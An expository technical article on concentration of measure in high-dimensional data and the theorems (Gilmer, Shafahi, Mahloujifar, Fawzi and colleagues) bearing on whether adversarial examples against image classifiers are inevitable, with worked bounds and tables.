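# Concentration of measure in image datasets and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

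## Adversarial examples, error regions and concentration of measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated distance, so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, which involve pictures, a neural network recognises a panda in a photograph but names some other animal after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could alter a network's prediction, and that networks with different designs or different training data tended to fail on the same altered images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers, which are far simpler, have the same problem.

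One possible explanation for adversarial examples is geometric. Some probability distributions over high-dimensional spaces have a property called concentration of measure, which means that almost all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. If images follow such a distribution, nearly every image is close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if it gets only 1% of them wrong, so a small change can cause an error. In 2018 and 2019 several groups proved theorems of this kind for data spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres and cubes. Photographs are not spread evenly over a cube, so the theorems apply to real classifiers only to the extent that real image data are also concentrated, which researchers have been trying to measure ever since. As recently as 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted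 Control*, left open whether adversarial examples arise mainly from geometry and the data or from the architecture of neural networks.

### Images as points, and the distance between them

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (aeroplanes, cats, trucks and so on). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each photograph is 3,072 numbers. An image is then a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. Computers store the values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

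Most work on adversarial examples uses one of two distances. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The attacker's budget, ε, is the greatest distance allowed between the altered image and the original. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up between 112 and 128. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are this one and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, adopted both because changes of this size should not alter an image's true label.

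The two budgets allow quite different attacks. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker could also use the whole ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to move one value halfway across its range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget.

Small budgets do a lot of damage to a network without defences. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that labelled 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. They then let a one-step attack move each pixel by up to 0.3, in whichever direction raised the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), and accuracy fell to 6.4%. Their remedy was adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it. In symbols, they looked for network parameters θ that achieve

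min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct label, L the loss and δ any change within the budget. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, which they ran as a series of small steps, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that come out of the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. Later networks beat that second figure.

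The second figure is an estimate of robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack within distance ε. Computing it exactly would require ruling out every possible harmful change within ε, which is intractable for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs still labeled correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower the count.

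### What counts as an adversarial example

Papers on this subject use at least three definitions, and some of the theorems depend on which one you pick. Call the classifier f and the ground truth c, so that f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x and c(x) is the correct one. Let x′ be an altered version of x, within distance ε. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what each compares f(x′) with:

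- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier changes its answer, right or wrong.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier fails to recover the correct label of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the altered input itself.

All three coincide when the classifier is right about the original and the change is too small to alter the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). For an accurate image classifier and a budget such as 8/255, both conditions hold nearly all the time, so experimenters can mostly ignore the differences among them.

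In other settings, the gap between the two definitions can be large. Diochnos and his co-authors studied rules over strings of random bits that output "yes" only when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 4 bits, and the learned rule depends on those 4 and 36 more. A typical string has about 20 zeros among the 40 bits, so an attacker must flip about 20 bits to change the learned rule's answer. The rule therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But an attacker can make it wrong with only about two flips, by changing the zeros among the 4 bits to ones. The correct answer is then "yes", while the learned rule still outputs "no".

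The definitions differ most clearly for a perfect classifier. If f agrees with c everywhere, it has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition, because it makes no errors. It can still have them under the other two definitions. A small change to an image near the true border between two classes may carry it across, and the changed image then counts as an adversarial example under both definitions, even though the classifier is right to change its answer. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason, and most work on concentration follows them. Any impossibility result that uses this definition must assume that the classifier makes some mistakes. From here on, "adversarial example" has the error-region meaning, except where a theorem uses another.

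### From errors to adversarial risk

For a set A of inputs, μ(A) is the probability that a random input falls in A. The error region E is the set of inputs that a classifier labels wrongly, and the classifier's risk, or ordinary error rate, is μ(E). The ε-expansion of E, written E(ε), is the set of points within distance ε of E, including E itself. Adversarial risk is μ(E(ε)), the probability that a random input lies within ε of the error region.

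The concentration function h(α, ε) is the infimum of μ(A(ε)) over all sets A with probability μ(A) ≥ α, where A(ε) is the ε-expansion of A. The distribution is concentrated when h is close to 1 for a small α and a small ε.

The link to adversarial examples, which Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, worked out for distributions in general, takes three lines:

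1. An attacker succeeds at x exactly when some point of E lies within ε of x, in other words when x belongs to E(ε).
2. So the adversarial risk is μ(E(ε)).
3. E is a set of probability μ(E), and no set of that probability has an expansion smaller than h allows, so adversarial risk ≥ h(risk, ε).

The bound applies to any classifier with that much risk, whether or not it is a neural network and regardless of how it was trained or on how much data.

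Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a ceiling on robustness. They defined intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness (one minus adversarial risk) that any classifier in a stated family can reach. For the family of classifiers with risk at least α,

intrinsic robustness = 1 − h(α, ε).

The third line above shows that it can be no higher. It is also no lower, because any set A of probability at least α is the error region of some classifier, namely one that answers correctly outside A and wrongly inside it. Finding the set that expands least is therefore the same task as finding the most robust classifier. α is usually set to roughly the error rate of the best classifiers available.

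That imaginary classifier also shows that the identity is stronger evidence when h is large than when it is small. A large h makes robust classification impossible for any classifier with that much error, whereas a small h shows only that a slowly expanding set exists. To exploit that set, a training method would have to know the correct label of every input and place the errors inside the set, which no training method does. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, similarly object that h does not depend on how classes are assigned to images.

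Mathematics textbooks define the concentration function using sets of probability at least one half, whereas a good classifier errs on only a few per cent of inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to these smaller error regions with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that expanding any set of probability at least one half by a distance b covers more than 99% of the space, and that a classifier has 1% error. If expanding the error region by b covered at most half the space, the remainder would have probability at least one half. Expanding the remainder by b would then cover more than 99% of the space, so it would overlap the error region. Some point in the remainder would then be within b of an error, but the remainder contains no such points by definition. An attacker who can move inputs by b can therefore raise the error from 1% to more than half, and by the original assumption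 one who can move them by 2b can raise it to more than 99%.

### The Gaussian case

Nobody has a formula for h for most distributions, but there is one for the standard Gaussian with ℓ2 distance. Each coordinate of a point from this distribution is an independent draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one such draw is at most t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.645.

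The answer comes from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem giving the least amount by which a set of given size must grow when expanded. In the oldest example, the disc has the shortest perimeter of all flat shapes with a given area. Under a Gaussian distribution, the set that grows least is a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat boundary. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, credit this result to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974 and Borell in 1975.

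Given that theorem, h is easy to compute. Take the half-space of points whose first coordinate is at most t, and choose t = Φ⁻¹(α) so that it has probability α. Expanding it by ε moves the boundary from t to t + ε. The new probability is Φ(t + ε), and so

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

With α = 0.05 and ε = 1 this is Φ(−0.645), or about 0.26. A classifier that errs on 5% of Gaussian inputs is open to attack on at least 26% of them once the attacker may move a point by one unit. The growth is quick after that:

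| ε | h when α = 0.01 | h when α = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Starting from 1%, the expansion reaches 99% of points at ε ≈ 4.65, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) and Φ⁻¹(0.99) are −2.326 and 2.326. This is the slowest growth possible. If the same 1% is split into two half-spaces of 0.5% on opposite sides of the origin, the expansion reaches 99% at ε ≈ 2.56.

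A distance of 4.65 is small compared with the length of a typical point, which is about √d, or about 55 in 3,072 dimensions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) quotes a standard bound showing that at least 97% of points have a length within 3 of the average. So an attacker who may move a point by about a twelfth of its length can turn nearly every input into an error, even though the classifier was right 99% of the time. In 784 dimensions the fraction is a sixth. Because the formula for h does not include d, the fraction keeps shrinking as d grows, and this is the sense in which high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable for Gaussian data.

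The Gaussian formula applies exactly to real pictures in one case, when Gaussian noise is added to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) considered a CIFAR-10 image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every value. A typical noisy copy lies at distance 5.54 from the original. If a linear classifier gets 1% of those copies wrong, its nearest error lies at distance 0.23, more than 20 times closer. When they tested neural networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the distances to the nearest errors they could find were close to what the half-space calculation predicts. But the experimenters chose the Gaussian distribution, and it describes only noisy copies of one picture, so the experiment doesn't show how the pictures themselves are distributed.

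Real images could behave very differently. If 5% of the images in a dataset formed a clump further than ε from all the others, a classifier could make all its mistakes inside that clump. Expanding the error region by ε would then add no new images, so h(0.05, ε) would stay at 0.05 and an attacker with budget ε could cause no additional errors.

Suppose that CIFAR-10 values were independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about their actual spread. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would be two standard deviations, and the table gives h = 0.64 for a classifier with 5% error, so no such classifier could be robust on more than 36% of images. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so the values are far from independent. The data therefore vary much more in some directions than in others, and some sets could expand more slowly than in the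 Gaussian case. In 2018, Mahloujifar and colleagues left for future work the question of whether h for real images rises as steeply as it does for the Gaussian within the small budgets that attackers use, or stays close to α.

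## Theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable on spheres and cubes

Some theorems about spheres and cubes start from a classifier's errors and show that nearly every point lies close to a misclassified point. Others start from the region of space to which the classifier gives a certain label and show that nearly every point of that class lies close to the region's edge. Only the second kind applies to a perfect classifier, so the two kinds lead to different conclusions about what better training could achieve.

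### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, devised a classification task that can be solved by measuring a point's distance from the origin. Each point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3. The sphere is chosen with equal probability and the point's direction is random. The classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on.

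The researchers know the correct label of every point in this task and can generate as many points as they like. They can also keep an attack on the sphere by rescaling the point to its original length after every small step, so the altered point remains a legitimate example of its class. Attacks restricted in this way test a popular explanation from that time, that adversarial examples are odd inputs lying off the surface where the real data are.

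A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. Yet attacks starting from random points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In a two-dimensional slice along random directions, the network's boundary ran almost exactly midway between the spheres, but in a slice along two directions found by attacks, the network misclassified the whole outer circle. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same training procedure produced networks in which the attack found no errors.

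The explanation they offer is a theorem about the inner sphere. Of all error regions with a given area, the one that lies farthest from the other points on average is a cap, meaning the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. They take this isoperimetric result from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. It remains to work out how far a typical point is from a cap:

1. In d dimensions, one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere behaves almost like a Gaussian draw with standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 500 that is about 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction you choose as north.
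2. A cap that contains a share α of the sphere therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√d above the equator.
3. A typical point is near the equator, so its distance to the cap is about the same.

The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is thus at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√d. With 1% error in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area lies within 12 degrees of the pole, far from most of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share of the area extends from the pole down to 6 degrees above the equator.

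This is the Gaussian calculation on a smaller scale, since a typical 500-dimensional Gaussian point has length 22.4 and the sphere has radius 1. The task has two spheres, but the proof only uses the even spread of points over one of them. As Mahloujifar and colleagues note, it therefore extends to any classification problem with data spread evenly over a sphere.

The limit on the average distance rises very slowly as the error rate falls. At 0.1% error it is 0.14. To double the limit from 0.10 to 0.21, a classifier would need an error rate below 2 in a million. At one error in 10 million the limit is 0.23. The network with no observed errors had an average distance of 0.18, so it did a little worse than it had to.

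The theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and real networks could have been much worse. To check, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs, each with five amounts of training data and four random starts. The designs ranged from a network with one hidden layer to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. At various moments in training, they measured the error rate on a million points and the distance from 100 points to the nearest error they could find. All the networks were close to the limit. The attack used to find errors may miss the nearest one, so the true distances could be somewhat smaller. The comparison also excludes the most accurate networks, because a million points are too few to measure their error rate.

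The symmetry of the sphere probably helps explain this closeness to the limit. All caps of the same size are equally good error regions on the sphere, so a network whose errors lie roughly on one side of a flat cut does nearly as well as possible, whichever way the cut faces. In real image data, some directions are much better than others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a 1% error region for MNIST that lies far from most digits, and concluded that no theorem as strong as theirs could hold for that dataset.

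### A network that learned the perfect answer

Among the three designs was a "quadratic network", which squares its hidden values where an ordinary network would set negative ones to zero. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where training determines the coefficients a. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If one of them is above 1, the network misclassifies the point of the inner sphere that lies on that axis, and if one is below 0.59, it misclassifies the corresponding point of the outer sphere.

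With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range, and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere. With a training set of one million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its coefficients were out of range. This hardly matters for a random point, because in a sum of 500 terms the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. But an attacker can move the point towards the axes with bad coefficients. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier of this type could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still misclassify only about one in 10¹⁴ points.

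Ordinary training does little to remove such rare errors. When the researchers started the quadratic network at a perfect solution and trained it further, the average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. The loss is lower when the network is more confident on typical points, and training increased that confidence by moving some coefficients out of range.

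The theorem in the two-spheres paper requires an error rate above zero, and a classifier can reach zero error on the paper's task. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the paper as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, but the quadratic network is a counterexample.

### Class regions on the sphere

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave an argument that works even if the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed points. They use the corrupted-instance definition, under which a perturbed point is adversarial if it gets any label other than the original point's class. Instead of an error rate, they assume a limit on how tightly the data can cluster. The density ceiling U of a class is the highest value of its probability density relative to the uniform density. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole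 sphere and 2 for one spread evenly over half of it.

The proof for the unit sphere goes as follows:

1. Let R be the part of the sphere that the classifier assigns to the class, and suppose that R covers at most half the sphere. At most one class can fail this condition. Let S be the rest of the sphere, which covers at least half.
2. Expand S by ε. By an isoperimetric inequality that goes back to Paul Lévy, a set covering at least half the sphere grows at least as much as a half-sphere does.
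3. The expansion of a half-sphere misses at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere, so the expansion of S misses no more than that.
4. A point of the class is safe only if it lies in R and is further than ε from S. All the safe points are therefore in the part that the expansion misses.
5. The density of the class is at most U times the uniform density, so the probability that a random point of the class is safe is at most U times the size of that part.

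A random point of the class is thus misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

1 − U · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

The proof measures ε along the surface of the sphere. The bound also holds for straight-line distance, which is shorter, and for ℓ∞ distance, which is shorter still. In 500 dimensions with U = 2, at least 90% of points are vulnerable at ε = 0.1 and more than 99.99% at ε = 0.2.

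The proof never uses the correct labels of the altered points, so the result covers even perfect classifiers. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin illustrate this in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Let the northern half of the sphere be class A and the southern half class B, and let the classifier classify points by the sign of the first coordinate, so that it is always right. In d dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates sum to 1, so the average square of the first coordinate is 1/d. In 500 dimensions, a typical point is therefore only about 0.045 from the equator, and a small step into the other hemisphere changes the classifier's answer.

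The new answer is correct, so the error-region definition would not count this as an adversarial example. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that when the class densities have a low upper bound, no labelling of the sphere, including the correct one, can leave much room between the classes.

### Class regions in the cube

Images with values from 0 to 1 are points in a cube, whose volume is 1 in any number of dimensions. In the cube U is just the highest value of the class's density. Mathematicians do not know which sets in a cube grow least, so Shafahi and colleagues borrowed the answer for the Gaussian. If you take a standard Gaussian point and apply Φ to each coordinate, you get a point spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. Two points at a distance of 2.5ε in the Gaussian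 space end up within ε of each other in the cube. The Gaussian inequality then carries over: a set of volume v in the cube has an ε-expansion with a volume of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π) · ε).

The rest of the proof is the same as for the sphere. For ℓ2 distance, a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

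The exponent printed in their theorem is −2πε², which overstates the bound's strength. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out the error and give the version above, which the proof supports.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the guaranteed share is 99.3%. The formula does not contain the number of dimensions, but distances across the cube grow as dimensions are added. In the cube for CIFAR-10 images, opposite corners are about 55 apart and two random points are about 23 apart, so a distance of 1 is small by comparison.

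This guarantee depends on U, though. For several budgets, the table shows the share of vulnerable images when U = 1 and the value of U at which the guarantee disappears.

| ε (ℓ2) | Guaranteed share when U = 1 | U at which the guarantee is zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 85% | 7 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 145 |
| 2 | over 99.9999% | 3.6 million |
| 3 | practically all | 36 trillion |

A class can easily exceed these values of U, because density in thousands of dimensions grows extremely fast as the region a class occupies shrinks. Suppose that a class fills a slightly smaller cube evenly, with each of an image's 3,072 values between 0.05 and 0.95. Then U is (1/0.9)³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁰, and the bound gives no information until ε reaches about 10.

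Human vision gives a simple reason to think that U is large for photographs. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it also applies to the labels a person would give, including "none of these" for the vast majority of the cube, which looks like noise. If U were 1, a change of ℓ2 distance 1 could make a person give a different label to 99% of the images in a class. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size could move every colour value by fewer than 5 of its 255 steps, or move a single value from minimum to maximum. People would still recognise nearly all the pictures, so U has to be above 100, and the same reasoning with a distance of ε = 2 puts it in the millions. For photographs, the theorem therefore shows little more than that they are far from evenly spread over the cube.

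But a high U does not help a classifier that makes mistakes. In the example of the slightly smaller cube, the data are as concentrated as before, because all distances have shrunk by a tenth. By the expansion formula above, with ε divided by 0.9, a classifier that errs on 1% of those data has adversarial examples within ℓ2 distance 1 for at least 68% of them. The bound from class regions is vacuous here because a classifier can draw the edge of the class outside the smaller cube, where there are no data, but doing so helps only if the classifier makes no errors inside. U and the concentration function h therefore measure different properties of a dataset.

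Shafahi and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for a class to have at least one vulnerable image. For ℓ2 distance, the region where the class has nonzero density must have a volume of at least ½ · exp(−πε²), which is about 2% of the cube at ε = 1. They note that with ε = √d the condition holds even if this region is a small cube with sides of 0.043, provided d is large. But √d is the length of the full cube's diagonal, so an attacker allowed to move an image that far can turn any image into any other.

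### Why the cube bound is weak for ℓ∞ attacks

The cube theorem guarantees almost nothing at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It uses the same formula for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, even though a budget of 1 is small in ℓ2 but lets an attacker replace the whole image in ℓ∞. At 8/255, the simplified bound is below zero, and under the more exact expansion formula, a set covering 50% of the cube grows to only 53%.

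Shafahi and colleagues concluded that a better proof could not fix this, because some sets really do expand this slowly. One example is the half-cube containing all images whose first value is below 0.5. An attacker can move an image into that set only by changing its first value, so being able to change the other 3,071 values doesn't help. Expanding the half-cube by 8/255 increases its volume from 0.5 to about 0.531, which is almost exactly what the formula gives.

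The same construction limits the argument from errors. If data are uniform on the cube, a classifier that is wrong exactly when the first coordinate is below 0.01 errs on 1% of inputs, and an ℓ∞ attacker with the usual budget can raise that only to about 4%. So adversarial examples are not inevitable for ℓ∞ attacks of realistic size, even on a uniform cube.

Most error regions expand much faster than this. Suppose instead that the classifier is wrong on the brightest 1% of images, measured by the sum of their pixel values. For evenly spread data, the standard deviation of that sum is 16, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise it by about 95, or nearly six standard deviations. The attacker can therefore move more than 99.9% of inputs into the error region. Only error regions that depend on very few pixels expand slowly, and it would be strange for a trained network to have such a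 region.

The guarantee is stronger for a class that takes up very little of the cube, because a small region has a relatively large share of its volume near its boundary. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, at least one takes up no more than a thousandth of the cube. If the images in such a class are spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube (so that U = 1,000), the exact form of the bound implies that at least 23% of them are vulnerable at 8/255.

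Shafahi and colleagues remark that guarantees for ℓ∞ are much stronger on the sphere than in the cube. This is partly because coordinates on the sphere are small. A typical coordinate of a point on the 500-dimensional unit sphere has a magnitude of about 0.045, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows changes more than twice that size.

They also have a theorem for sparse attacks, which change a few values by any amount and leave the rest alone. An attacker who may change k of the d values succeeds on a random image of the class, or finds it already misclassified, with probability at least

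1 − 2U · exp(−k²/d).

In a CIFAR-10-sized cube with U = 1, changing 130 of the 3,072 values is enough for a 99% guarantee. As before, the guarantee disappears when U is large.

### The general theorem for Lévy families

Spheres, cubes and Gaussians all show the same behaviour, and Mahloujifar and colleagues, in the 2018 paper that linked adversarial risk to the concentration function, proved a theorem that covers them together. It concerns normal Lévy families. Such a family is a sequence of spaces, one for each number of dimensions d, each with a distance and a probability distribution. There must be two constants k₁ and k₂, the same for every d, such that

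1 − h(½, b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²d).

If you expand any set of probability one half by a distance b, the share left uncovered shrinks exponentially as b² or d grows. For the unit sphere, the bound on half-spheres lets us take k₁ = √(π/8) and k₂ very close to ½.

The theorem follows from this definition and the proof by contradiction that extends concentration from large sets to small error regions. For a classifier with risk α, an attacker can reach more than half of all inputs with any budget above

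b₁ = √(ln(k₁/α)/(k₂d)).

To reach all but a share γ of inputs, the attacker must move a further distance b₂, which is the expression for b₁ with γ in place of α. On the 500-dimensional sphere with 1% error, b₁ is 0.13, compared with 0.10 from the cap calculation. The result is less precise because it does not require knowing which sets grow least. Reaching 99% of inputs takes b₁ + b₂, or 0.26. The published statement puts both logarithms under a single square root, which would give 0.18. This cannot be right, because expanding a 1% cap until it covers 99% of the sphere takes 0.21. The proof in the full version of the paper adds the two distances.

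These budgets shrink like 1/√d, but the same authors often describe the perturbations as order √d because they use different units. If typical distances in the space are about 1, as on the unit sphere, the attacker needs about 1/√d. If typical distances are about d, the attacker needs about √d. In both cases, the perturbation is roughly 1/√d of the distance between random points.

Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two inputs differ, is a case where √d is the natural way to put it. Suppose that each of the d values of an input is an independent draw, from any distribution whatever. For this situation, Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality due to Talagrand: if an error region has probability α, an attacker who can change b values reaches at least 1 − exp(−b²/d)/α of all inputs. Going from 1% to 99% then takes about 3.03 · √d changes:

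| Values per input (d) | Changes that suffice | Share of the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 784 (MNIST size) | 85 | 11% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 size) | 168 | 5.5% |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels in colour) | 1,178 | 0.8% |

Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises the middle figure from 168 to 238. According to the theorem, even if the error rate falls faster than any power of 1/d, but more slowly than exponentially, nearly all inputs remain open to attacks that are vanishingly small relative to the size of the space.

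Many normal Lévy families are known, including the ball, the set of rotations of d-dimensional space, and the set of all orderings of d objects. The orderings show that concentration does not require independent coordinates, since the position of one object restricts the positions of the others. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that natural spaces are more likely than not to be Lévy families, but none of the proofs for the known families covers photographs.

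### Assumptions and ways out

The theorems differ in what they assume:

| Theorem | Data | Must the classifier make errors? | Must it label every point? | Change needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilmer and colleagues | spread evenly over a sphere | yes | no | ℓ2, about 1/√d of the radius |
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | any classes with a bounded U | no | yes | about 1/√d of the radius for moderate U |
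| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | any classes with a bounded U | no | yes | ℓ2, about 1 for moderate U |
| Shafahi and colleagues, sparse | any classes with a bounded U | no | yes | about √d values for moderate U |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any normal Lévy family | yes | no | about 1/√d of a typical distance |

In addition, the three results from class regions apply only to classes that receive at most half of the space.

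All of these theorems prove that adversarial examples exist but give no way to find them. In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues compare twelve theoretical results on adversarial attacks. Seven come with an algorithm, but those of Gilmer and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues do not. An attacker who tries random changes will usually fail, because in high dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that leads to the error. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practice. They still consider the theory a plausible high-level explanation of the weaknesses found in real classifiers, and they expect later theorems to use assumptions that are more realistic and easier to check. Their judgment covers a broad range of results, some of which concern particular types of network and do not involve concentration.

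Shafahi and colleagues list several possible ways around their theorems. An adversarial example might exist but be too hard to compute, which would protect a classifier in practice. A classifier could also assign "don't know" to most of the cube and label only images near the data. The theorems would then no longer guarantee that an attacker can obtain a wrong label, but the attacker could still easily push images into the "don't know" region, which for many purposes is as harmful as a mistake. They also suggest compressing images to fewer dimensions, which could help if it doesn't raise U much or lose the information needed for classification.

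The most important way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is for U, the upper bound on the density of images, to be large. Photographs might lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the cube, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. Such a surface has no volume, so the density on it is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues respond that adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the surface and makes U finite, so the theorem applies to the noisy images. They regard the question in their title as "ill-posed" without a stated dataset, attacker and distance, because the limit on robustness depends on all three.

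Adding noise to the images makes the theorem apply in principle, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful. With noise of up to 8/255 in either direction, the copies of a single CIFAR-10 image fill a box with sides of 16/255, and their density is about 10³⁷⁰⁰. If a class had a maximum density that high, the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached 52, and the cube's diagonal is only 55. A class with many varied images has a lower maximum density, but it would have to be lower by thousands of orders of magnitude for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. If images do lie on a low-dimensional surface, a limit on robustness has to come from how the data are spread along that surface.

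## Robustness limits computed from image generators

An image generator is a neural network g that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Its possible outputs form a low-dimensional surface of images, and the distribution of the codes determines a distribution along that surface. The code usually comes from a standard Gaussian distribution in about 100 dimensions, for which the concentration function has an exact formula. If g does not stretch distances too much, the distribution of images retains some of that concentration.

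### Passing concentration through a smooth map

Suppose that moving a code by a distance t never moves its image by more than L·t. L is the generator's smoothness constant, or Lipschitz constant, and is smaller for smoother generators. The proof for the cube used a map of this kind, with L about 0.4, and the same argument works for a generator. If a set A of images has probability α, so does the set of codes that produce them. Expanding that set of codes by ε/L adds only codes whose images are within ε of A.

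For the generated images, therefore,

h(α, ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves this bound for any smooth map and points out that it does not involve the number of pixels or the length of the code. For a given error rate, the bound depends only on ε/L. With 5% error, it guarantees that at least 26% of images lie within ε of an error when ε = L, as in the Gaussian case, but only 5.5% when L is 20 times ε.

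### A bound for any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the same transfer with the prediction-change definition, so their bound doesn't need the classifier to make errors. Let pᵢ be the share of generated images that the classifier assigns to class i, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). The codes for all the other classes together have probability 1 − pᵢ. Expanding them by ε/L takes in part of class i, and summing over the classes shows that the classifier changes its answer within ε for at least a share

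Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ε/L) − Φ(aᵢ)]

of images. At ε = L this is 68% for two equally common classes and 89% for ten. (Their smoothness condition is more general than a constant L, and even allows the generator to jump.)

The bound is exact when the generator stretches all distances equally and a flat boundary separates the codes of two classes. Other boundaries can make classification far less robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard, in which the label alternates between neighbouring unit cubes of the code space. With 100-dimensional codes, a move of 0.05 can change the label of more than 99% of codes on the checkerboard, but of only 4% when the boundary is flat and runs through the centre.

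They also show that adversarial examples carry over between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on a small share s of images, the same change to an image fools both for at least the share of images that the bound guarantees for one classifier, minus 2s. This fits the early observation that different networks tend to fail on the same altered images.

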